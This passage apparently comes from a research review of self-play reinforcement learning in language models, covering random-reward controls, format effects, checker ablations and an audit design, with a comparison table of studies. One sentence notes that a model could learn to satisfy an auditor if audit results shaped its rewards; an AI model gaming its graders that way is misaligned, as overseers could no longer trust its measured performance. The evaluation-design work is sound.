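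Format accounted for 82% of the reported gains across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Lyu found that format had almost no effect in a pair of 32B models, or on mathematics problems without answer options, where the models boxed nearly all their answers before and after training. Most of AZR's mathematics benchmarks also lack answer options. But Lyu studied models trained on existing mathematics problems, and nobody has made the same comparison for AZR, which learned its answer format on programming tasks.

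### Other models, and training without the check

Developers can answer the objection by testing models that do not improve under random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often fail to help Llama 3 and OLMo-2, so AZR's gain of 3.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B is in one respect better evidence than its larger gains on Qwen. That gain is also modest, and SimpleRL, a method that trains on curated mathematics problems, gained 4.5 points with the same model.

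Llama is not a perfect control either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped it on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the others. Whether such rewards help a model depends on the task, so a developer has to run the random-reward comparison on the same model and benchmark as the reported gain.

The other reply is to remove the check and see whether the gain disappears. In *Survive or Collapse*, Python accuracy rose from 14% to at least 67% with the filter on problems and fell below 1% without it. If Qwen3-4B-Base had needed only some training to bring out what it already knew, accuracy should have risen without the filter too. But the unfiltered runs still graded answers correctly. With the filter in place, rewarding agreement did almost as well as rewarding true answers.

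Wu and colleagues tested the effect of correct grading, though not in self-play. They generated random arithmetic expressions that Qwen2.5 could not have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. This is good evidence that correct grading matters when the model cannot recall the answers from memory. However, long arithmetic is a narrow skill, and habits such as writing code without running it have less chance to help with it.

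### What a convincing test needs

A test should use a fixed set of outside problems that the solver never trains on. Ideally, people or a program would write these problems after the base model's release. Developers should also report accuracy on the kind of problem the system trains on, because a broad average can hide a collapse there, as it did in *Survive or Collapse*.

A test of the reported gains should cover several base models from different families. Agreement between a 4B and a 9B Qwen model is weak evidence against memorisation, since both may have learned from the same leaked material.

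A test of whether the gains are real should include a run without the checker, of the same length and with the same settings. Removing the checker's filter on problems shows whether filtering matters, and keeping the filter but grading answers at random shows whether correct labels matter. A developer needs both runs to attribute the gains to the whole checker.

Finally, someone should audit a sample of the labels without letting the results affect training. If the results influenced the rewards, the model could learn to satisfy the auditor, and the audit would no longer be independent. The sample need not be large, since 400 randomly chosen labels give a margin of error of about four points when accuracy is near 75%.

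| Study | Fixed outside problems | Several model families | Run without the checker | Separate label audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, but some probably leaked | Yes, Qwen and Llama | No | No |
| *Survive or Collapse* | Yes | No | Yes, without the gate | In part, using executor outputs |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | Yes | No | No | No |
| Haluptzok and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on puzzles from Codex | Not needed, since each puzzle is its own test |
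| *False Frontiers* | Yes | No, two Qwen models | No | Yes, by a stronger model |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. The theorem-proving experiments in *CompassPlay* and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* use a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems, but the solver trains on those theorems, so the experiments measure progress on known targets rather than on new problems.

The most obvious gap is that neither Zhao and colleagues nor *CompassPlay* reported a run of AZR with random rewards. This is also one of the gaps that would take the least compute to fill. A 200-step run of CompassPlay took 95 GPU-hours, including the extra work of comparing gradients, so a random-reward run of the same length should take fewer.
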